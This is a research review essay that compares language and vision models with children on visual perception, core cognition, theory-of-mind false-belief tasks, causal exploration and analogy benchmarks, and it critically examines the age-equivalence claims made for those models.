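There is a reasonable case for counting the second kind of success. Children also use aids, such as following a line with a finger or drawing a route with a pencil, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which children express visual reasoning by drawing before they can explain it. By Millière and Rathkopf's argument, an unfamiliar method still counts if it works on new cases. An engineer who needs a system to read wiring diagrams has no reason to care whether it follows the wires visually or by running a program.

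But the child baseline measures only how well children solve the puzzles by looking at them. A child who traces a line with a finger still has to see which way it continues at each crossing, which is where Gemini went wrong. If a program does this step, the score no longer measures the ability the children used.

The Qwen scores show that results with code depend on more than visual ability. Without code, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B were only one point apart. With code, Qwen3.7-Plus gained about 6 points and Qwen3.8-27B gained 20, which left them 15 points apart. Presumably Qwen3.8-27B is better at writing programs or at knowing when to write them.

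Code also helps more on some visual tests than on others. In Kimi's table, Python raised the five models' scores by 2 to 5 points on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with images. On ZeroBench, a much harder visual test, it raised them by 17 to 23 points, roughly doubling most of them. The same table includes Moonshot's own test of basic perception. No model reached 60% on it, although all five scored above 80% on BabyVision with Python. Without human scores on Moonshot's test, it's hard to know how bad 60% is, but the gap between the two tests is a reason not to treat a high BabyVision score with code as proof that models have solved basic perception.

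The score without code is the better one for comparing models with children. It would help if developers also tested models with only the tools a child might have, such as enlarging the picture and drawing on it. If a model did as well with those tools as with full Python, programs that solve the puzzle outright would have contributed little to its Python score.

### Does practice explain the gains?

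The benchmark's puzzles are public, so later models may have seen them in training. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles without using the test items. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small model. They made 1,400 new puzzles the same way the benchmark's were made, removed duplicates, and trained the model on them by rewarding correct answers.

After training, the model's BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. It improved most at completing flat patterns, by 22 points, and got slightly worse at visual tracking. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training encouraged longer reasoning in words, which doesn't help a model follow a line. The scores for individual puzzle types are rough, though, because each type has only about 18 puzzles.

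A gain of under 5 points is far smaller than the 37-point difference between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, so training on this set is unlikely to explain the later scores. Training on a much larger scale might explain them, since a program can generate millions of mazes and tangled lines with their answers, and large developers have far more computing power than the eight processors that Chen and colleagues used for three days.

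Training a model on similar puzzles isn't obviously cheating. The benchmark began with material from children's textbooks, so some of the children may have practised similar puzzles at school. The important question is whether the skill carries over to other tasks. A child who has learned to follow tangled lines on paper can usually follow a tangled cable behind a desk. To test whether a model's skill carries over in the same way, researchers would need new types of puzzle that its developers hadn't trained it on, and would have to keep the answers private.

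### Weaker on what comes early

Before BabyVision, Li and colleagues reported evidence at the 2025 machine learning conference ICML that models can be worse at what children learn early than at what children learn late. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about images and videos, covering twelve concepts. They tested 230 models with 11 prompts each and rotated the answer options.

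These are some of the results for adults and for two OpenAI models from 2024:

| Concept | Stage assigned | Adults | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Continuity | Sensorimotor | 78.9% | 63.4% | 64.0% |
| Perspective-taking | Concrete operational | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| Conservation | Concrete operational | 88.9% | 70.0% | 78.4% |
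| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82.0% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Tool use | Formal operational | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

Both models scored higher than the adults on the two "late" concepts and well below them on the four earlier ones. Averaged over all the models, scores were significantly higher on the formal operational concepts than on those from either earlier stage.

How surprising this is depends on the stages, which Li and colleagues took from Piaget's theory. They assigned only understanding intentions, tool use and mechanical reasoning to the last stage. Placing the understanding of intentions at around age 12 is questionable, because 11-month-olds in Stojnić and colleagues' experiment already expected an agent to keep pursuing the same object. Toddlers also use simple tools, such as spoons. If understanding intentions and tool use counted as early abilities, mechanical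 reasoning would be the only late one, and models would be doing very well at two things that children begin to do young.

CoreCognition's questions are also deliberately harder than those in experiments with children. Infants only have to reach or look to show object permanence. In one type of question, the model gets a video of someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling them, and has to say where the ball is. A model that has object permanence can still answer wrongly because it failed to track the right cup.

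The human scores come from adults, 20 of whom Li and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the questions. The adults did about equally well on all three stages, which suggests that the questions on early concepts weren't harder. But their scores can't show whether a four-year-old would pass. The size of the gap between people and the best models is also somewhat uncertain, because the differences reported in the paper imply a human average of about 91%, while its table of results gives 87%.

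On average, early abilities lagged behind later ones, but even in 2025 this wasn't true of every model. The paper lists full results for 30 models, and eight of them had a higher average raw score on the sensorimotor concepts than on the formal operational ones. They include six of the eight models the paper classes as reasoning models. InternVL3-78B, for instance, scored 74% on object permanence and only 35% on understanding intentions.

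### Size, prompts and dependence between abilities

Larger models usually do better on tests. Li and colleagues fitted a line to score against model size for each concept, and found that scores on seven of the nine earlier concepts improved significantly less with size than scores on the formal operational ones. On perspective-taking, larger models did worse. The open models ranged from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, but they also differed in age, training data and design, so the fitted lines don't isolate the effect of size.

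Most changes to the prompt made little difference, but a short explanation of the concept being tested raised accuracy by more than 6%. Li and colleagues think the explanation helps a model retrieve knowledge that is spread across its parameters. It may also just clarify what the question is about. In either case, the models had some of the knowledge they seemed to lack but had difficulty using it.

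The researchers also found that models' scores on permanence, spatial understanding and continuity correlated only weakly with their scores on most later concepts. They argue that early abilities support later ones in children, and that the weak correlations suggest models lack this support.

Scores on most of the twelve concepts in CoreCognition, including most of the early ones, strongly predicted how well the same models did on 26 other public benchmarks. The main exceptions were perspective-taking and intuitive physics. Early-concept scores were therefore good predictors of more advanced performance elsewhere, even though they were poor predictors of the later concepts in CoreCognition. But a correlation across different models can't establish that one ability depends on another within a model. Testing that would mean improving a model's grasp of permanence, for example, and seeing whether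 its later abilities improved too.

BabyVision offers a newer and simpler example of how one model can outscore another on expert-level questions but do worse on visual tasks. In Qwen's tables, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.8%. On BabyVision without code, however, Opus 4.6 scored 12.6% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7%, so the exam scores would have been a poor guide to choosing between them for a visual task.

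### Concept hacking

A model can answer a CoreCognition question correctly because it has seen many similar pictures, without understanding the concept. To control for this, Li and colleagues altered the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the same question had the opposite answer, while keeping the rest of each scene as it was. They call this method concept hacking.

One of the original pictures shows a bridge stretching out to sea. It looks narrower in the distance, but its real width is the same throughout. Knowing this requires perceptual constancy, the understanding that an object keeps its size when it looks smaller. In the altered picture, the bridge really does get narrower. Li and colleagues interpret the possible results as follows:

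| Original picture | Altered picture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the concept |
| Right | Wrong | It relies on a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | It lacks the concept and is right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the concept |

A model that always answers that the bridge keeps its width gets one picture right and the other wrong. The IntPhys physics benchmark uses the same principle in its crossed sets of videos.

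GPT-4o made this mistake with the altered bridge. It said that the converging lines "create an illusion of decreasing width", which was true of the original picture but not the altered one. Across all the pairs, it did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. Some other models did the reverse, apparently because they took appearances literally. Most models scored above chance on both versions, but almost none did equally well on the two, whereas people did. Larger models were not reliably better.

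The control catches an error that an ordinary accuracy score would hide, and it would be just as useful in a test with age norms. But 45 pairs across twelve concepts average fewer than four per concept, too few to diagnose a failure in any one of them. A model might also fail an altered picture because it can't judge the edges of the bridge precisely and falls back on what bridges are usually like. That would be a problem with perception, and the model might still understand perceptual constancy.

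BabyVision makes this explanation more plausible because it found that the models of the time were poor at this kind of fine visual detail. Researchers could test the explanation by making the bridge taper more sharply or asking the model to compare the two ends in the picture before it answers. They could also give the pairs to children, since the altered bridge might fool them at some ages and not at others.

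## What age does a model reach on tests of understanding other minds?

The best-known study of theory of mind in language models placed OpenAI's GPT-4 at the level of six-year-olds in 2023. That age depended heavily on how the study scored the answers, and an earlier model that had passed the original stories failed slightly altered versions. Leading models now score so high on the standard tests that researchers can no longer convert a score into an age.

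### Maxi and the chocolate

Most of these studies use false-belief tasks, which test whether a child can predict what someone will do when that person is wrong about the facts. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, describe the classic version from 1983:

1. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play.
2. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer.
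3. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where he will look for it.

The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move. Three-year-olds typically choose the drawer. The experimenter also asks control questions, such as where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it. A child who gets these wrong has lost track of the story, so their answer to the main question is poor evidence of how well they understand beliefs.

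In another common version, the child opens a crayon box, finds sweets inside and predicts what someone who hasn't looked will think is in the box.

Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies. In their main analysis, children aged 30 months gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. Guessing between two places would be wrong only half the time, so these children consistently expected Maxi to look where the chocolate really was. Children did worse than chance up to about 3 years and 5 months, and better than chance from about age 4.

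The average reached 50% at 44 months, and the odds of a correct answer then rose 2.94 times with each year of age. If p is the proportion of correct answers and a is age in months, the curve is

p / (1 − p) = 2.94^((a − 44) / 12).

At 56 months the odds are 2.94 to 1, which makes p equal to 2.94/3.94, or 74.6%.

The type of story (a moved object or a box with unexpected contents) made no reliable difference to scores, and neither did whether Maxi was a doll or a real person. Presenting the move as a deliberate trick nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer, but scores still rose with age in much the same way.

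Country mattered more, with odds 2.27 times higher for Australian children than for American ones, and 1.48 times higher for American children than for Japanese ones. On the curve above, the gap between Australia and Japan corresponds to a little over a year of age, so a model's age equivalent could shift by that much depending on the comparison group.

### Kosinski's 40 tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 false-belief tasks to 11 language models. The study appeared as a preprint in February 2023, and the final version was published in PNAS in 2024. Half of the tasks resembled Maxi's story, and the others involved containers with misleading labels. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and doesn't look inside.

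A research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote the stories, so that models couldn't repeat answers to published ones. The models completed two sentences about each story. One tested whether the model could name the bag's actual contents, much like a control question for a child. In the other, Sam called a friend to report finding a bag full of something, and the word the model supplied showed its prediction of what Sam believed was inside.

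A model could pass a false-belief story by assuming that the main character is always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three control versions of each story, in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for Sam's story, she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, which made eight stories and 16 sentences to complete.

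To solve a task, a model had to get all 16 right. A model that picked between the two foods at random each time would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski described as "on par with six-year-old children". GPT-3.5-turbo and the slightly older GPT-3-davinci-003 each solved 20%. The smallest and oldest models solved none.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 one story a sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which mentioned only a bag of popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would report popcorn. Chocolate became the more likely answer when the misleading label appeared, and a certain one once the story said that Sam had not looked inside. The prediction therefore changed when Sam's likely belief changed, which is better evidence than a correct final answer alone.

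### Ullman's altered stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had replied to the first version of the preprint within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), he wrote four variations on each of two of Kosinski's stories. He tested them on GPT-3.5, which Kosinski calls GPT-3-davinci-003 and which had done best in the original study.

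In one variation, the popcorn bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag. A child who understands the original story, where Sam is wrong because she can't see the popcorn, should have no trouble with this version.

GPT-3.5 also gave a 98% probability to Sam believing the label when she couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark, rather than John, thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket a 99% probability.

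Some of the model's answers depended on trivial details. In the transparent-bag story, "popcorn" was its more likely completion of a sentence about what Sam loves eating, but an accidental extra space in the text switched the answer to "chocolate".

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine correctly multiplies a hundred pairs of small numbers but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski answered that eight hand-picked failures can't show how often a model fails, and that GPT-3.5 might not understand transparency.

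Kosinski was right that eight examples don't give a failure rate, but the final version of the study reports one. With the revised stories, GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 60% of tasks without the true-belief controls and 20% with them. Ullman's diagnosis therefore holds for this model, which often predicted a false belief where there was none. GPT-4 did much better with the same controls.

Ullman didn't test whether people get the altered stories right. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave these kinds of alterations to 757 adults, who failed on half of them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that models still did significantly worse than people. But the adults' results show that the changes weren't as trivial as Ullman had assumed. Researchers would need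 to test children on the altered stories before using them to judge a model's age.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out why models fail it. They concluded that models often don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That inference depends partly on physical knowledge, such as knowing that a bag is see-through, but failing to make it still counts against a model's theory of mind, because understanding that people learn things by seeing them is a basic part of that ability.

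### Children aged 7 to 10

Kosinski took the children's scores from earlier research. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, collected their own, from 37 children aged 7 to 8 and 36 aged 9 to 10 at two schools in the Netherlands. In spring 2023 they gave the same tests to 11 models:

- a first-order false-belief story, about where Sally will look for a ball that Anne has moved;
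- a second-order story, about where Sally thinks that Anne thinks an ice-cream van is;
- Strange Stories, in which children explain white lies, jokes, sarcasm and the like;
- the Imposing Memory test, with true-or-false questions about what one character believes about another's beliefs, sometimes several levels deep.

The younger children took the first three tests and the older ones took the last. To check whether the models had memorised the published tests, van Duijn and colleagues also gave them two rewritten versions of the false-belief tests and Strange Stories, one that changed only details such as names and objects, and one that told a new story requiring the same kind of reasoning.

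GPT-4 did best overall. It scored close to perfect on Strange Stories, even the rewritten ones, and was the only model to do well on the Imposing Memory test, which had never been published. But both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored well below the children on new second-order false-belief stories. Most of the 11 models scored below the children overall, including all four that had not been trained to follow instructions.

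The children themselves averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order story, although children usually pass such stories at 4 or 5. They had to read the story on a screen and type their answers, and two thirds of the marks were for explaining why Sally would look there. Van Duijn and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment in which 15-month-olds appeared to pass a version that measured only where they looked, though psychologists dispute what it shows. The age at which children appear to understand false beliefs can therefore range from 15 months to over 7 years, depending on how they have to answer.

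Typing is no obstacle to a language model, so the first-order results overstate the models' ability relative to the children's. The low second-order scores on new stories are more informative, because the models did worse on them than children who were struggling with the format. However, Van Duijn and colleagues do not report children's scores on the new stories separately, so those stories may just have been harder.

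### Adults and the new curtains

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with adults. On the false-belief test, all three models and the adults scored at or near the maximum, on both published and newly written stories. These scores can't show what age a model has reached, because a bright six-year-old and an adult could both get a perfect score.

Harder tests separated them, though a low score didn't always mean that a model lacked the ability being tested. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below the adults on such questions, usually because it answered that the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely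 that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so it had been able to make the inference but had avoided giving it as a definite answer.

LLaMA2-70B beat the adults on the original questions, but the correct answer to the key question was always that the speaker didn't know. Follow-up tests suggested that the model tended to attribute ignorance even when the story didn't support it. From the first scores alone, Strachan and colleagues would have ranked LLaMA2-70B above GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had the skill being tested and LLaMA2-70B may not have.

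### Models of 2025 and 2026

The 2023 models are now several generations old. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* concluded that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can still fail when researchers make simple changes to the format. It also distinguishes between predicting someone's mental state in words and acting on that prediction, because models don't always act on the predictions they state.

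Models that reason before they answer seem to handle altered stories better, as the title of *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests. In one of the paper's examples, about who thinks who has a crush on whom, Claude became confused without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it worked through each character's beliefs unprompted. Since the survey draws on research from several years, some of the brittleness it describes may come from models that answered without reasoning first.

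In a study of 41 open-weight models by Trott and colleagues, cited in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were also more sensitive to what a character could be expected to know.

Some researchers now use tests other than questions about stories. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to plan actions that will lead others to hold certain beliefs, without talking them into it. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and outperformed the human participants, although changes in context affected it more than them. Failure on a question about beliefs predicted failure on the matching planning task for some models but not for GPT-5, so researchers can't assume that answering questions is the easier skill and that planning builds on it.

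GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model in these experiments. The experiments don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do on altered stories, and none of them includes a new comparison with children of known ages.

### Has the model seen the test before?

Psychologists have been publishing false-belief stories since 1983, so models have very probably met many of them in training, along with the right answers. Contamination can help a model in several ways, and researchers need different changes to detect each one:

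| Change to the story | Example | What a model can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| New names and objects | Van Duijn and colleagues' first rewrite | Memory of the exact wording |
| New plot, same reasoning | Van Duijn and colleagues' second rewrite | Memory of the plot |
| Small change that reverses the answer | Ullman's transparent bag | A rule that the main character is wrong |
| Contents or places swapped | Kosinski's reversed stories | What is usually true |

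The last check matters because a model can answer correctly without following the story. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally then moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. If the fork starts in the bedroom and ends up in the kitchen, the same prediction is wrong.

A lower score on new stories doesn't prove contamination, because the new stories may be harder. Strachan and colleagues controlled for this by giving people both the new and the published items. On a test of understanding hints, LLaMA2-70B did better on the new items, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. People also did better on the new items, so the model's higher score was probably due to easier items.

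Once researchers publish new stories, later models may train on them. Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem called "training away", in which a developer corrects a model on each example it fails, so its score rises even if it still solves the tests the same way. They recommend testing open models whose parameters no longer change, but that rules out closed models such as GPT-4.

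In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggested that the sudden improvement in newer models probably came from explicit training or engineering for such tasks. They proposed testing for this with a transparent container, where a model trained on the tasks should still wrongly predict a false belief. But a model could also make this mistake because it doesn't connect seeing with knowing, as Pi and colleagues found, and adults have trouble with altered stories too. Pang and colleagues' other suggestion, to use tasks with a radically different structure, would be more convincing.

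The reasoning that newer models write out gives some direct evidence that they are familiar with these tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reports that models sometimes remark that a story is a classic false-belief test. These models might be recalling how such tests work instead of thinking about the character, even when their answers are correct.

An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how knowledge of research on false beliefs can mislead a model. Alice leaves her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one. There are also two other containers. People divided 100% among the four containers according to how likely Alice was to look in each, and on average gave the blue one between 59% and 71%, depending on the version of the story. Asked to predict these averages, GPT-5 answered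 80–85%. In 46–62% of its reasoning traces, it cited research findings, such as studies in which 80–90% of people choose the original container. But those studies typically used two containers, not four, so their results didn't apply here.

### The same answers or the same method?

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in models comes from two different uses of the term. It can mean that a model infers the same mental state from an action as a person would, or that it uses the same method as a person to make the inference. Most studies that credit models with theory of mind compare answers, while most that deny it use altered stories to argue that the methods differ, so both kinds of study can be right about the same model.

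They favour comparing methods, and use the mirror test to explain why. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would behave like a child who recognises their own reflection, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

Altering the stories is one way to compare methods, but Hu and colleagues warn that alterations can add difficulties of their own. One test item describes a hard drive that holds audio files but is "confusingly" labelled as video. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. A reader may take "confusingly" as a hint that somebody will be confused, and so expect the engineer to be wrong despite her boss's advice. A model could fail the item because of this hint rather than because it misunderstands beliefs. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what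 else a test demands, adding controls for those demands, and measuring how well people do instead of assuming they would be perfect.

Kosinski had already argued for judging by behaviour. Following Alan Turing, he points out that people credit one another with thought without first inspecting how others do it. He then imagines replacing each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room in which an operator follows instructions. No operator understands Chinese, but if the whole system behaves exactly as the brain did, Kosinski would credit it with understanding and theory of mind. Since a single room has no theory of mind and the full replica does, he concludes that theory of mind must emerge somewhere in between. He leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

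This thought experiment supports the view, which Ullman also accepts, that a machine could have theory of mind. It doesn't help decide whether GPT-4 has theory of mind, because the replica matches the brain in everything it does, and GPT-4 matches people only on some tests.

Kosinski also argued that if models pass the tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. Ullman rejects both options. A test can be valid for children, who have seen far less text, and still be a poor test for a model that may pass by other means. Van Duijn and colleagues add that decades of research link children's scores on these tests to their social abilities in everyday life. Comparable evidence for models is only beginning to appear.

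Requiring models to use the human method would be too strict, partly because psychologists don't agree on what that method is. People may apply a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states more directly from what they observe. As Millière and Rathkopf argue, what matters is whether a model's method works on new cases.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple programs to read the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The programs could separately identify what a character believed and what was really true, so the models had the information that a false-belief task requires. Altering the activity that represented these beliefs dramatically changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, which suggests that the models also used this information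 to answer.

### Was GPT-4 at the level of a six-year-old?

Kosinski took the ages from Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis. On its main curve, however, children reach 75% at about 4 years and 8 months. Extended to age six, the curve gives about 93%. Kosinski doesn't explain in the preprint how he arrived at six.

The two percentages also measure different things, since children's scores are the share of false-belief questions they answered correctly, while GPT-4's score is the share of tasks on which it got all 16 completions right. Suppose a child had a 90% chance of getting each completion right, independently of the others. That child would solve 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks, and Kosinski's comparison would place them below the average three-year-old. Real children might find the all-16 rule even harder to meet, since Kosinski cites research on errors that 4- to 6-year-olds make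 when a character's belief is true. This rule lowers GPT-4's apparent age and the choice of six raises it, so its real age equivalent on these tasks is unknown.

Earlier versions of the study gave very different ages. In March 2023, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT-3-davinci-002 solved 70% of tasks, and compared the model with six-year-olds. In the final version, the same model solved 5%. Its successor, davinci-003, fell from 90% to 20%. Ullman says the preprint compared the 90% score with nine-year-olds, while 20% is below the average for three-year-olds. These drops came from changes to the stories and the scoring.

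GPT-4's pattern of scores also differed from a six-year-old's. It solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks but only 60% of the moved-object tasks, whereas children find the two kinds equally hard. The two scores correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, and Kosinski argues from this that a single ability drives both. But most of the models solved few or no tasks of either kind, so the correlation depends largely on GPT-4.

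Kosinski's study showed that, by mid-2023, GPT-4 could solve 30 of 40 newly written false-belief tasks under a scoring rule that guessing, or always expecting a false belief, would almost never satisfy. This result doesn't establish that GPT-4 had a six-year-old's understanding of other people. Even to show that it scored as well as a six-year-old, researchers would have to give children all eight versions of each story, probably over several sessions, and score them by the same rule.

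## Do models reason about causes, tools and analogies as children do?

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue that language models pass on what people already know, while children find out new things by exploring. Their early experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, and at least one newer model does much better on a similar task. Mathematical discoveries made by AI systems in 2026 refute the strongest version of the argument but not a narrower one.

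### Transmission and discovery

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (online 2023, print 2024) that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which lets people use knowledge that others have gathered. In their terms, a model imitates, because it learns to predict what people have written. If people repeat a mistake often enough, a model that predicts text well will repeat it too, whereas a child who has a wrong idea about a toy can test the idea and see that it is wrong.

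This builds on Gopnik's theory that babies learn like scientists, by running experiments and revising their beliefs, as summarized in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*.

Gopnik returned to the subject in July 2026 with an essay in The Humanist Review, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), which uses the stories of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem, a clay creature, comes to life and gets out of control. Gopnik told the John Templeton Foundation that many stories about AI follow this pattern but don't describe what current systems do. In the folk tale of stone soup, strangers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. In the analogy, much of a model's apparent intelligence comes from the people who wrote its training text.

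### Drawing a circle with a teapot

The tool experiment compares knowing which objects go together with finding a new use for one of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* describes how Yiu and colleagues gave descriptions of everyday objects to 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. They first asked which objects went best together, such as a compass and a ruler. Then they asked which object could serve a new purpose, for example whether a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove could be used to draw a circle without a compass. The right answer is the teapot, because you can trace around its bottom.

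Children got 88% right on the first kind of question and 85% on the second, and adults got 84% and 95%. The models scored between 59% and 83% on the first, but between 8% and 75% on the second. Guessing among three objects would give about 33%, so the model that scored 8% consistently chose a wrong answer, probably the ruler, which people mention together with compasses.

The best model, however, was only 10 points behind the children even in 2023. Yiu still concluded that models "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on conventional wisdom" as a young human can. A multiple-choice test that one model mostly passed is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The claim looks weaker still now that OpenAI's o1 has outscored adults on the tool-use questions in Li and colleagues' CoreCognition benchmark, though those questions differ from Yiu's and have no child data.

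### The blicket detector

Experimenters can set a blicket detector, a machine that lights up for blickets, to follow a disjunctive rule, where any one blicket activates it, or a conjunctive rule, where only two together do. In earlier experiments, where an experimenter chose what to demonstrate, preschoolers inferred conjunctive rules more readily than adults, who tended to assume that one object was enough.

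In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged 4 and 5 choose how to test an on-screen machine with three objects. The children first watched a video of two other machines, which either made it clear that one was conjunctive and the other disjunctive or left this ambiguous. They could then test the new machine for as long as they liked.

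On average, the children made the machine light up within 24 seconds but played for about three minutes. They tried an average of 3.7 to 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, depending on the condition. Afterwards they were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, though they made mistakes. They also repeated combinations and placed the same objects on the machine in a different order. These extra tries were unnecessary if the only possible rules were the two in the video, but Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children may have been considering other rules.

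*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) gave language models the problem as text. The prompt described what happened on each machine, then asked which objects were blickets and which earlier machine the new one resembled. If the descriptions of the earlier machines were ambiguous, the correct answer to the second question was that the model was unsure. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did badly. LaMDA later scored low on blicket tasks in Kosoy and colleagues' 2023 study.

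These failures are weak evidence that models can't explore, because the models only read about the machine, while the children handled it. Four-year-olds might also have failed if they had only heard a description.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, removed this difference by letting six models choose their own tests. Two of the four objects worked the machine, and the solver had to name those two and the rule. The team called the objects "nexioms" to avoid the familiar word "blicket".

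| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

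GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models trailed the top human performers on conjunctive rules, but they defined top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The 24 trials per rule consisted of six arrangements of objects, each run four times, so GPT-5's lead over the average adult is less certain than the percentages make it look.

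The team also measured how informative the tests were. With four objects there are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, which makes 32 possible explanations. If N explanations fit the evidence before a test and M fit it afterwards, the test has provided

log₂(N / M)

bits of information. A test that halves the list provides one bit, so five such tests would leave a single explanation. When they solved the conjunctive problem, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average and adults used 11.2, while the top performers used 8.5. GPT-5 was therefore about as efficient as a typical successful adult.

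Choosing a test is only useful if the learner sees its result. In another experiment, adults proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12% identified the right objects under the conjunctive rule, compared with 69% of those who saw the results of their own tests. This supports Gopnik's emphasis on exploration, at least for people.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) suggests that something similar holds for models. In a harder blicket task, models alternated between guessing and testing for 45 turns. Models that more often ran tests against their own guesses solved the task more often.

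These results don't show that GPT-5 explores like a child, because the only people the 2026 study tested were adults. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which model agents handled disjunctive rules reliably but failed on conjunctive ones, a bias found in adults but not in young children. Most of the models in the table show the same weakness.

Models may also have practised this kind of problem during training. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated training puzzles, includes one in which a model must work out from earlier results whether a blicket detector will light up. Replacing "blicket" with "nexiom" doesn't hide the problem's structure from a model trained on such puzzles. However, these puzzles supply the evidence, so they don't directly teach a model to choose its own tests.

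### KiVA: seeing a change and applying it

Applying a known rule to something new is another way to go beyond what one has seen. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KiVA*, tested this with pictures of toys and household objects that change in colour, size, number or orientation. Each trial has up to three questions:

1. What changed? For example, the number of objects.
2. How did it change? For example, one object was added. Only those who got the first question right see this one.
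3. Which of three pictures shows the same change happening to a different object?

The team tested 250 adults, 42 children aged 3 to 5 and four models, the newest being the December 2024 version of o1. Three models, including o1, were better than the children at recognising that an object's colour or rotation had changed. But their scores fell at the second question and again at the third. On the third, o1 did worse than the children on changes in number and on reflections, in which an object is flipped into its mirror image.

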